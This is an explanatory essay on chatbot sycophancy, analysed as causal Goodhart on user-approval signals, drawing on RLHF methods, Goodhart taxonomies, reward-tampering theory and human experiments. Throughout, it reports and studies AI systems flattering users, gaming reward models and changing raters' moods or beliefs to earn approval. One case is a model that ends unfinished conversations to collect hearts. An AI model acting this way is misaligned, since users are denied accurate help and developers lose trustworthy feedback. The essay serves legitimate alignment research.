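# Flattery and sycophancy as causal Goodhart on user-approval signals

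## How user approval becomes a training signal

Sycophancy, in research on AI chatbots, means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the situation called for correction or doubt. Developers train and select chatbots partly on signs that people approve of the replies, and many researchers suspect that this rewards sycophancy. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a plan to open a café, and the plan works only if every customer comes back twice a week. One reply might point out that assumption and suggest testing it before signing a lease. Another might call the plan bold and well thought out and wish the user luck. If the user gives the second reply a thumbs-up, training on that rating would reward sycophancy.

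An approval signal is any record of a user's or annotator's liking that a developer uses to train or choose a model. It can be a click, a choice between two replies, or the result of a live test. The rater is the user or paid annotator whose approval the developer records.

### Where approval acts on a model

A chatbot begins as a base model, which can continue a text but has no consistent way of answering questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days, describes the next two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts with good replies, written by people or existing models, and train it to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and the developers update the model to make highly rated replies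 more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several scores at this stage, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The weight given to each score affects how the finished model behaves.

People cannot rate every reply that a model generates in training, so developers usually train a second model to stand in for them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes this reward model as a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Its training data are often pairwise preferences: a rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. The common way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of preferring reply A to reply B to the difference between their scores r:

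P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The formula does not include the raters' reasons for their choices. If 73 raters out of 100 prefer the praise of the café plan to the criticism, the reward model will tend to score the praise about a point higher, and reinforcement learning will then push the chatbot towards praise, whether or not it is deserved.

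*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a complete version of this loop at Meta, for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compare alternative replies and rank them by how engaging they are. Reward models trained on these rankings select the best of several candidate replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and also supply the score for reinforcement learning. Meta releases the resulting model, samples the new conversations and repeats the process; the team went through fifteen versions. Engagement was the declared aim, which makes the product rather different from an assistant that people consult about a business plan, though most of the training process would be the same.

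Developers can also skip the annotators and train on users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this with the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Users gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand. The researchers assembled a million conversations, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to estimate how likely a reply was to receive one. They used that estimate as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They call the reactions "practical proxies" and do not claim to optimize satisfaction itself.

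A heart or a thumbs-up is harder to interpret than a choice between two replies. It attaches to one reply, with no alternative to compare, and the user may be reacting to something several turns back. Nie and colleagues had this problem when they modelled thumbs-up clicks. Users tended not to reward a clarifying question but did reward the concrete answer that came later, so the models scored long answers above questions. Clicks also clustered at the end of conversations, around thank-yous and good-nights. The models gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the quality of the latest reply. The team concluded that these models were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning.

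User approval also influences which version the developer ships. In a live test, usually called an A/B test, the company randomly assigns some users to a new model and others to the current one, then compares how the two groups behave. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Nie and colleagues typically gave each group 10% of the traffic and measured engagement over seven days. Because a live test compares whole models, it can favor changes that did not come from the reward model. If new fine-tuning data, for instance, unintentionally makes a version more flattering and users like it better, that version can still win.

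### How users differ from paid annotators

Paid annotators usually follow written instructions, and they often judge conversations in which they have nothing at stake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the requests themselves. Han and colleagues regard this distance as a weakness, because annotators may not want what ordinary users want. It could also protect against flattery, since someone who judges a stranger's café plan has no savings in the café and may have less reason to prefer a reply that praises it.

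End users rate replies about their own lives, so the conversation is often about the rater's state, meaning their mood, beliefs and self-image at the moment of rating. In the Meta AI data, hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and what the researchers call AI bonding. When Han and colleagues trained a model to earn more hearts, the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The few users who react also represent everyone else in the signal, though there is little reason to think they are typical.

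A deployed chatbot may also have stored information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on a fixed set of prompts, with and without a matching user profile placed directly before the question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The users were synthetic personas, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people would have rated the answers written with a profile higher. OpenAI reported that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase.

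### Sycophancy, flattery and social sycophancy

The word "sycophant" dates from ancient Athens, where it came to describe people who made false accusations for personal advantage. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that this history implies a motive, whereas researchers apply the term to chatbots based on what the chatbots write. Researchers also count quite different behaviors as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's conduct in a quarrel, supporting a user's political views and failing to question how a user frames a request for advice. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

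In the simplest case, a user gets a checkable fact wrong, such as writing that Nice is the capital of France, and the chatbot agrees. Had the user written Paris, agreeing would have been correct and useful, so a plain count of agreement would penalize a model whenever users were right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) avoids this by defining agreement as sycophantic when the model repeats a user's false claim although it would otherwise have given a different answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply the same principle to claims that people can't simply look up. They first label the user's claim, for example as valid, refuted, contested or a matter of values, and only then judge whether the reply should have challenged it.

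Flattery is a form of sycophancy in which praise exceeds what the user or the work deserves. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simple arithmetic problem, where warm congratulations suit a five-year-old who solves it but "Great work!" is flattery if the solver is an engineer. The paper's measure estimates how much praise a reply contains and how much was warranted, given the quality of the contribution and the ability expected of the person, and counts only the excess.

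By this measure, 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excessive praise. The rate varied greatly by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of replies to moral reasoning and 0.3% of replies to chemistry questions, which suggests that flattery is most common where no answer key exists. Those are also the subjects where people disagree most about how much praise is too much. Two experienced schoolteachers, given only a definition of praise, agreed with each other moderately well (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and with the researchers less well (0.45 on average), so the percentages depend partly on the researchers' own standard for how much praise is deserved.

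A reply can be sycophantic without praising anyone or endorsing a false statement. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the positive self-image that a person tries to maintain in company. A socially sycophantic reply protects the user's self-image in ways that make its judgment less useful, either by affirming that image or by withholding a correction that would threaten it. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. A human commenter replied that visitors should take their rubbish home when there are no bins. Across eight models, the study found emotional validation in 76% of replies to personal questions, compared with 22% of human replies.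 It does not treat the human replies as the right answer, and some of the extra comfort may have been welcome and harmless.

### Goal and proxy

The developer's goal is to help the user. OpenAI described a similar goal in its published guidelines for its models in early 2025, in which, according to The Decoder, it asked for "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". Nobody can record whether advice helped at the moment a user clicks, since a café the user asked about may take a year to fail, so developers measure approval as a proxy. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

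The heart-emoji experiment shows the tendency at small scale. Han and colleagues trained three models that differed only in how heavily their training weighted predicted hearts. In a live test, the moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the heavier weight by 28%. Average helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%. Users often give a heart as they leave, and the most heavily optimized model said goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, including some in conversations the user had not finished.

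The helpfulness score in that experiment came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so it is also an approval signal. The experiment shows one proxy diverging from another, and only suggests how either relates to the goal. The extra goodbyes could also have arisen without anyone feeling flattered, because the model had learned from a habit of users who were leaving anyway. The Goodhart literature distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail, and a rise in approval alone does not show which one occurred.

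The thumbs-up on the café plan has the same ambiguity. The user may have liked praise before opening the chat, in which case the reply suited an existing taste for agreement and left the user much as before. Or the user may have arrived with doubts, read that the plan was bold and well thought out, felt proud, come to believe it, and clicked for that reason. This would be an induced change, in which the reply raised the rating by altering the rater's state. Both could be true at once. If the user already had a taste for agreement, a developer might look for raters who value correction, but new raters would help less if the praise worked on them too.

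*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to take seriously the possibility that a reply changes the user who rates it. Flattery between people often has an audience, while a chatbot's reply usually reaches the user alone, and so it acts mainly on how that user sees themselves. Evidence is harder to find. Batzner and colleagues reviewed how researchers measured sycophancy and found no study that explicitly measured how people perceive it, let alone what it does to them. The developer's log doesn't help either, because it holds the same thumbs-up whether the reply pleased a taste the rater already had or changed the rater. How to read the rest of the evidence depends on this distinction. To make it, someone has to observe the rater before and after the reply, or compare raters who received different replies.

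## What causal Goodhart means and when flattery is a case of it

Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, sorted the failures of proxies into four kinds and illustrated each with height and basketball:

- Regressional Goodhart: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing favorable noise. A random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who is 6'3".
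- Extremal Goodhart: very high values of the proxy occur in unusual circumstances, where the old relationship breaks down. The tallest person on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal Goodhart: the proxy and the goal go together, but someone raises the proxy by a means that does nothing for the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who takes up basketball in order to grow taller.
- Adversarial Goodhart: someone with a different goal learns what the proxy is and makes it come out high. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

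In causal Goodhart, a proxy and a goal are correlated because the goal causes the proxy or some third thing causes both. An observer who sees a high proxy value can therefore usually expect a high goal value, but can't assume that raising the proxy will raise the goal. If someone raises the proxy by a mechanism that bypasses the goal, the goal doesn't change. Garrabrant tentatively gives the example of a person who avoids doctors because hearing nothing bad about one's health usually goes with being healthy. He advises working out the causal structure before acting, and checking that raising the proxy would really raise the goal.

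He wrote, "I also cannot think of a good AI example." He thought that most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where the error could arise, and that those that did could easily avoid it. That fairly describes an image classifier, which returns a label and has no effect on what the picture shows. A chatbot is different if the people who read its replies also grade them. His later co-author David Manheim was more concerned, arguing in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that causal mistakes by AI agents are a harder problem than people usually appreciate.

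*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides causal Goodhart by where the regulator, the party that relies on the metric, acts in the causal graph. The regulator may act on a shared cause of the metric and the goal. For example, if a teacher trains general test-taking skills, pupils may do better on two correlated tests, but their results on one will predict their results on the other less well. The regulator may instead act on an intermediary, a variable through which the goal normally affects the metric, so that the metric can rise while the goal stays the same. In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades.

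A regulator can also bring this about through someone else. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, the regulator gives an agent an incentive to raise the metric, and the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored, perhaps because it had never varied before. They class this as causal Goodhart by metric manipulation. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Chatbots are a fairly close parallel. The developer is the regulator, approval is the metric, and the ignored cause would be how the reply makes the rater feel.

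Researchers disagree about whether causal Goodhart requires a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that it doesn't, because a regulator's own action can break a relationship the regulator had understood correctly. Their example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, argues that every Goodhart failure is a mistake about the causal diagram. On this view, if acting on one variable seems to break the diagram, the diagram must have left something out. Both accounts describe the windmills equally well, but the second is more useful to a developer, who can look for the missing variable.

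### Two routes from a reply to a thumbs-up

With approval signals, the missing variable is the rater's state. A reply can lead to approval by helping the rater, as when the café owner clicks thumbs-up because the criticism was useful. It can also lead to approval by changing the rater's state, as when the owner clicks thumbs-up because the praise felt good. Help also affects the rater's state, because useful advice tends to make people feel more capable.

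That last arrow means that changing the rater is not a fault in itself. A clear explanation changes what a user believes, and the user may rate it highly for that reason. The change becomes causal Goodhart when it raises approval without a matching gain in help. Sometimes making the user feel better is itself a form of help. A person who writes to a chatbot the night after a funeral may need comfort more than information, and a developer who counts only information as help would misclassify a good reply.

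Some invented numbers make the structure easier to follow. Let H stand for how much the reply helps, and F for how good the user feels about themselves after reading it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the probability of a thumbs-up is

P(thumbs-up) = 0.2 + 0.4H + 0.4F

In ordinary conversations people feel better about themselves when they get better help, so that F = 0.2 + 0.6H. Substituting this into the first equation gives

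P(thumbs-up) = 0.28 + 0.64H

A developer who never measures F will see thumbs-ups rise steadily with help. Each extra 0.1 of help brings roughly six more thumbs-ups per hundred replies, which makes the thumbs-up look like a good proxy.

An ordinary reply with H = 0.6 leaves the user at F = 0.56 and earns a thumbs-up with probability 0.664. Suppose a reply drops some of the criticism and adds enough praise to raise F to 1. Help falls to 0.4, but the probability of a thumbs-up rises to 0.76. A developer who still relies on the second equation will conclude that help has risen to 0.75, when it has fallen by a third. With F at 1, the flattering reply earns more approval than the ordinary one as long as H stays above 0.16, which is almost three quarters below the ordinary reply's 0.6.

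A long-standing taste for agreement can produce the same figure. Suppose the owner has always liked praise, and this liking adds 0.224 to the probability whenever a reply contains praise. The owner's view of themselves stays at the usual level for that amount of help, F = 0.44, and the probability is again 0.76.

| Reply | Help (H) | Feeling about oneself (F) | Probability of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
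| Ordinary advice | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.664 |
| Praise that changes the rater | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Praise that suits a standing taste | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

Only the column for F separates the two kinds of praise, and filling it in requires someone to ask the user.

Praise that changes the rater fits the cobra effect, because F always varied with help until a reply raised it separately. It also resembles an intervention on an intermediary, because help normally affects approval partly through F. The choice between these labels matters little. Metric manipulation is also a reasonable name, because the rater produces the approval report, so a reply that alters the rater alters the measuring instrument.

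### Selecting, training and agency

Praise that suits a standing taste is harder to classify. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case that they call an ignored additional cause, where the metric M depends on the goal G and also on some factor X that the regulator overlooked:

M ~ normal(X + G, σ²)

If a developer samples many replies and keeps those with the most approval, some will be kept because they contain praise. The developer has only selected among replies, without intervening on anything, so this is not causal Goodhart by the 2018 definitions. It is regressional if the amount of praise is distributed like the noise the developer expected, and extremal if it isn't. Purely regressional failure is mild, and Garrabrant's advice is to keep choosing the option with the highest score. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether regressional failure belongs under Goodhart's law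 at all, since an imperfect measure that is no worse at the top of its range than elsewhere has not stopped being a good measure.

Many studies find only that raters prefer agreeable replies, which is compatible with regressional Goodhart and an unchanged rater. A theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) ties the growth of agreement in training to the covariance between agreement and the learned reward, but that covariance doesn't show why raters liked agreement.

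However, the distinction between selecting and acting differs from the distinction between taste and induced change. Suppose training teaches a chatbot to add praise to replies that would otherwise lack it. The praise raises approval without making the replies more helpful, which meets Garrabrant's definition of causal Goodhart even if the rater's tastes and feelings stay the same. Induced change is treated separately for a practical reason. If raters already like praise, a developer can estimate how much it raises their ratings and subtract that amount. If praise works by changing people, the increase depends on how the reply affects each reader, which makes it harder to correct for.

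It is also unclear whether causal Goodhart applies to live tests. Garrabrant holds that it disappears when people only sample from existing options and don't act to raise the proxy. His example of a safe procedure is choosing between algorithms by their scores on test inputs, since the choice doesn't affect how well an algorithm performs. A company that runs an A/B test and ships the version with more thumbs-ups seems to be doing the same thing.

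His example depends on test inputs that stay the same whichever algorithm processes them. Users in a live test don't stay the same, because each version writes to the people who then produce its score. If one version scores 0.664 with ordinary advice and another scores 0.76 by lifting F to 1, the company's choice changes neither version, but the second scores higher only because it acted on its raters. The company is sampling among models that each intervene on users. Longer tests make this worse. In the Meta tests described earlier, each group used its version for seven days, so by the end of the week the candidate would have been measured on people it had already been talking to for some time.

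Garrabrant could reply that whether this is causal Goodhart depends on where the developer observed the correlation between approval and help. If the developer had compared many earlier versions, some of them flattering, and found that the popular ones also helped more, then picking the most popular of a similar batch would risk only regressional or extremal failure. But a developer who observed the correlation in the replies of one unflattering model has no evidence about versions that raise F on their own. The second case seems more common, because the first requires a measure of help that is independent of approval.

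The situation changes again when a frozen reward model, which developers no longer update, replaces the rater. Nobody reads the replies during reinforcement learning, so there is no mood or self-image for them to alter. The chatbot can only learn to produce text that scores well under a fixed formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) classifies the over-optimization of reward models as specification gaming, which means scoring well by exploiting the way a designer specified the reward. Flattery's effect on people can still influence training in two ways. Praise may have already affected the annotators whose preferences trained the reward model, in which case the reward model has learned to give high scores to text that changes people. And when developers release a model, collect new ratings and retrain the reward model, as Meta did over fifteen versions, the ratings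 of affected users shape later training.

A third dispute is whether a chatbot's flattery belongs under adversarial Goodhart, as it might if the trained model is an agent with goals of its own. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial category is too broad and that, unlike the others, it is defined by agents and not by statistics, so the categories can overlap. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is, underneath, one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Flattery could then be adversarial because an agent brings it about and still work through a causal mechanism. The cobra effect is also both, since an agent produces it by causal means.

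A model can also flatter without planning to. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) leaves open whether a system would need advanced causal reasoning to exploit its source of reward, and quotes Daniel Dennett that "competence often precedes comprehension". If flattering replies earn more reward, each training update makes them slightly more likely, whether or not anything in the network represents the user's feelings. Whether the model plans matters more for choosing a remedy. Garrabrant suggests that keeping a proxy secret may help against adversaries of ordinary intelligence, such as employees who would otherwise game the metric. Secrecy would not prevent flattery that arises in training, because the reward shapes the model even if nobody tells the model what the reward measures.

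### Formal work on changing the source of feedback

Computer scientists studied systems that alter their own feedback before chatbots were widely used. In reinforcement learning, Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which encourages the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the learning system, or agent, receives. An agent tampers when it inappropriately influences the process that produces the observed reward. In one form, feedback tampering, the agent influences how people train or update the reward function.

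In one worked example of reward tampering, an agent in a small grid is supposed to carry diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake, but the agent can also step on tiles that change the reward function directly. An agent that maximizes observed reward will make the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then deliver both. In reward gaming, by contrast, an agent exploits a flawed reward function without altering it. A chatbot that flatters live users to change their ratings would be closer to tampering, while one that exploits a frozen reward model would be gaming it.

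To find out where an incentive to tamper could arise, the paper uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with one type of node for the agent's decisions, another for its rewards and a third for everything else. Influencing a variable can serve as a means to reward only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. The test works in one direction. If no such path exists, the incentive is absent, but a path shows only that the incentive may exist, since the strength of an arrow could be zero. In the chatbot graph, the rater's state lies on a path from the reply to approval. The graph therefore gives no assurance that training won't favor changing the rater, and it takes experiments to find out whether training does. (Path-specific objectives, a proposed repair, would reward a system only for effects along approved paths.)

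Everitt and colleagues cite computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to generate more likes, and note that if this is true, present-day systems already tamper with their reward. They call something tampering only if it breaks conditions the designer was relying on, so a designer has to say which influences on a user are acceptable. Their analysis also assumes that the agent learns while it acts in the world that supplies its rewards. They expect much of it to carry over in some form to training on stored data but do not work this out, so the analysis applies more directly to training on live users than to the standard method with a frozen reward model.

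One of their proposed solutions calculates the reward from the feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy designed to have as little influence as possible. For the café owner, this would mean scoring the flattering reply by the standards the owner would have had without the flattery. The agent then gains nothing by changing the owner's standards, though someone has to estimate what the unflattered owner would have wanted.

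A graph of this kind shows which incentives are possible. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that whether a learning system responds to them also depends on the learning method. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender built to predict clicks can improve its accuracy by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The incentive to change users may exist but have no effect if the learner never observes the consequences of its actions. The paper calls such an incentive hidden, and calls it revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would come to act on it.

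The researchers built two tests simple enough that a learner would act on any incentive revealed to it. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the honest prediction is zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. In the other test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. They set the learner to value only the current round, so it should never cooperate.

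Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same, but many learners now gave up points in the present round to influence the next one. Failures became more common with larger populations and more frequent selection. They occurred even when selection followed every round, apparently because a learner that cooperates now has probably also cooperated in the previous round and is collecting the benefit. One ordinary algorithm, Q-learning, also failed in three of five runs without any selection, because it picked up the same correlation.

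A simulated news recommender gave similar results. Showing a user an article increased their interest in similar articles, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With selection between learners, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the user base changed more quickly. The extra drift appeared only among learners that were already more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the simulation, and that the experiment shows only how selection can increase it.

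These results bear on Garrabrant's claim that choosing between algorithms is safe. A company also selects between learners when it runs live tests, and in these experiments selection favored learners that had changed their environment, although the step-by-step training gave them no incentive to. The analogy is imperfect because population-based training selects repeatedly among many candidates, while a company tests a few versions at a time and may reject one for other reasons. The experiments show that selection can reward a change in users, but they don't measure how much this happens in chatbot development.

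Context swapping, a countermeasure tested in the same study, rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's action goes to another. It reduced failures in the two simple tests nearly to the ordinary level, with some exceptions for small populations under very frequent selection, but did not work well in the recommender. A chatbot company could do something similar by moving users between versions during a test, so that no version benefits from a mood it created the day before. This would not help when a reply flatters a user who clicks straight away, because the change in mood and the reward then occur in the same turn.

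Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the rater's state into the mathematics. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a fixed function assigns a reward to each action. They index that function by θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ, so the same action may earn one reward from the person as they were and another from the person as they have become. A designer must decide which of these evaluations counts:

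- Real-time reward: the person judges each step in the state they are in at that step.
- Final reward: the person judges everything afterwards, in their final state.
- Initial reward: the person's original state supplies the standard throughout.

The paper uses the example of Bob to compare them. An AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He would currently rate this content at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further piece at +100. If the system maximizes real-time reward, it loses 100 at the first step, recovers it at the second and is ahead from the third, so its best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him. Under final reward, the system gains from the first step, because Bob rates the content only after it has changed him.

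A thumbs-up is a rating of that kind, since the café owner clicks after reading the praise. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual method of training chatbots on human preferences to final reward, because annotators look back at finished replies. They write that, without special measures, such training may lead a model to win annotators over by any available means, including flattery. Their analysis also shows that a system can have reason to influence people even if it plans only one step ahead. Clickbait, for example, wins a click immediately, and the system would have to plan further ahead to account for the loss of trust that follows.

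Freezing the standard at the start has a different drawback. Suppose developers train a therapy chatbot on a reward model of a user's current preferences, and the user currently approves of some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot will encourage these habits, even if the user would later have questioned them. The paper calls this reward lock-in and adds that regular retraining may not fix it, because a locked-in user may ask for more of the same. A frozen reward model leaves no live rater to manipulate, but it can preserve any flattery the original raters approved of.

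The paper examines eight objectives and finds that each either permits influence people would object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. The problem is partly philosophical. The owner who wanted a frank opinion this morning may be delighted with the praise tonight, and the mathematics doesn't settle which of these preferences should be used to rate the reply. A developer can leave that question open when checking whether approval still tracks help, and only needs to know whether the rating rose because the owner changed and whether the owner got better advice.

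### Telling an induced change from a standing taste

Carroll and colleagues say a system influences a person if the person's way of evaluating things develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. An experimenter can approximate this comparison by randomly giving participants either a flattering reply or a plain one with the same advice. Participants report how competent they feel and how confident they are in their plan, both before and after the reply, and then rate the reply. If praise works by changing people, feelings of competence and confidence should rise more in the flattered group. If it only suits a taste people already have, only the ratings of the reply should differ between the groups. The plain group is necessary because writing about their plans may be enough to make people more confident.

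A rise in confidence would show only that the reply affects the rater's state. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports one such result, in which people thought themselves more intelligent and empathetic after talking to agreeable models. Separate evidence is needed to show that the rater's state affects approval. If the extra approval came mainly from participants whose feelings had changed, that would support induced change, though people who are easily moved may also be generous raters. A cleaner test would raise some participants' opinion of themselves another way, such as with a favorable score on an unrelated quiz, and then show everyone the same reply. If those participants rated it higher, their state would be the only plausible reason.

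Experimenters can also ask for the rating again later, when a good mood will have faded but a taste for praise presumably will not. In the invented numbers, a user whose feelings return to their ordinary level of F = 0.44 would now give a thumbs-up with probability 0.536, while a user with the standing taste would stay at 0.76. But a belief can last much longer than a mood, so an owner who is now convinced that the plan is sound may rate the praise just as highly a week later. And after a long enough delay, the user learns how the advice turned out, which could lower the rating in either case. For the café plan, the next morning would be about right, before the owner has signed a lease or served any customers. Hindsight ratings, a proposed repair, deliberately wait for the consequences, so they serve a different purpose.

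An uninvolved person can also rate the same conversation. Praise for someone else's café is unlikely to make a stranger feel proud, so the stranger's rating largely excludes the effect of praise on self-image. If strangers like the flattering reply as much as the owner does, a general taste for agreeable writing, or some real merit in the reply, would be enough to explain the owner's approval. If only the owner likes it, the praise may have changed how the owner feels, or the owner may have a standing taste for praise of their own work, which a stranger has no occasion to show. To distinguish these two explanations, the experimenter would still have to measure the owner's state before and after the reply.

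## Experiments on people: whether flattery raises ratings and changes the rater

Early research on sycophancy in chatbots rarely involved people. Batzner and colleagues sorted the methods into five kinds: giving the model a description of a user to please, asking it "Are you sure?", planting misleading words in a query, pairing an image with a false description, and having a second model judge the replies. Only one paper in the sample used crowdworkers, and they rated the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues recommend that researchers who don't measure anyone's perceptions use a narrower term such as "agreeableness bias".

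Several teams have since run experiments in which people talked to more and less sycophantic chatbots. Most of the experiments measured participants' opinions of the chatbot and also their opinions of themselves or the topic.

### Mood

The best-known early finding comes from *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), in which B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them either praise or generic feedback. Some of the people who received praise knew it was unrelated to their performance. Compared with people who received generic feedback, they still reported a better mood, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the computer. Their answers were similar to those of participants who believed the praise was sincere.

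The experiment doesn't show that the better mood caused the higher opinion of the computer, since people may like a computer for being polite, whatever their mood.

The newer experiments mostly measure whether participants enjoyed the conversation or found it satisfying. These ratings are more like a thumbs-up than a measure of mood, since a person can enjoy hearing agreement and feel no better afterwards. There is more evidence on whether flattery changes beliefs than on whether it changes mood.

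### Beliefs and certainty

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Some participants talked to a chatbot that validated their views and others to one that challenged them. Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to talk to them. The study was a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

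Rathje and colleagues found that a one-sided presentation of facts made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, whereas validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If that is right, a chatbot can strengthen someone's beliefs without making the conversation more enjoyable, and vice versa. This counts against one version of induced change, in which the café owner clicks thumbs-up because the reply has convinced them that the plan is sound. It doesn't count against the version in which praise makes the owner feel better about themselves, since validation might work that way.

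Political opinions have no answer key, so greater certainty may sometimes be justified. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task where participants' beliefs could be checked. In the study, 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning debugged two faulty models, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. A separate language model with access to the solutions identified what the student had misunderstood and passed this on to the chatbot. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same kind of information, but the highly sycophantic one had instructions to support the student's view anyway. The researchers wanted to vary only agreement, not the amount of flattery.

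Before and after each session, the students rated 12 statements about the task on a scale from −100 (confident that it was false) to 100 (confident that it was true). Confidence in a correct belief raised a student's score, and confidence in a mistake lowered it. After adjusting for differences such as the student's starting score, the researchers estimated that the sycophantic chatbot lowered the final score by about 22 points. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly, so the chatbots mainly affected how strongly students held them. The less sycophantic chatbot improved beliefs that had been wrong at the start, while the sycophantic one left them much as they were.

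Students also did worse work with the sycophantic chatbot. They achieved an average of 5% of the available improvement in the models' performance, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement, compared with 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot. They spent 47.4% of their time with the sycophantic chatbot relying on irrelevant or incorrect advice, compared with 3% with the other one. One student received confirmation of a mistaken idea, along with irrelevant code, and then spent several turns trying to make the code run.

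Yet the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference in ratings, but the difference in performance was large. A developer training on these ratings would have had little reason to prefer the chatbot that helped. But students gave the less sycophantic chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternative ideas, and they believed their models had improved more with it. Asking users about their progress might therefore reveal a problem that asking about helpfulness would miss.

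These results show that approval was a poor measure of help, but they don't clearly show that sycophancy changed the students. Agreement did not raise the ratings, and the sycophantic chatbot mostly preserved mistakes the students already had. The less sycophantic chatbot was the one that changed their beliefs, and it improved them.

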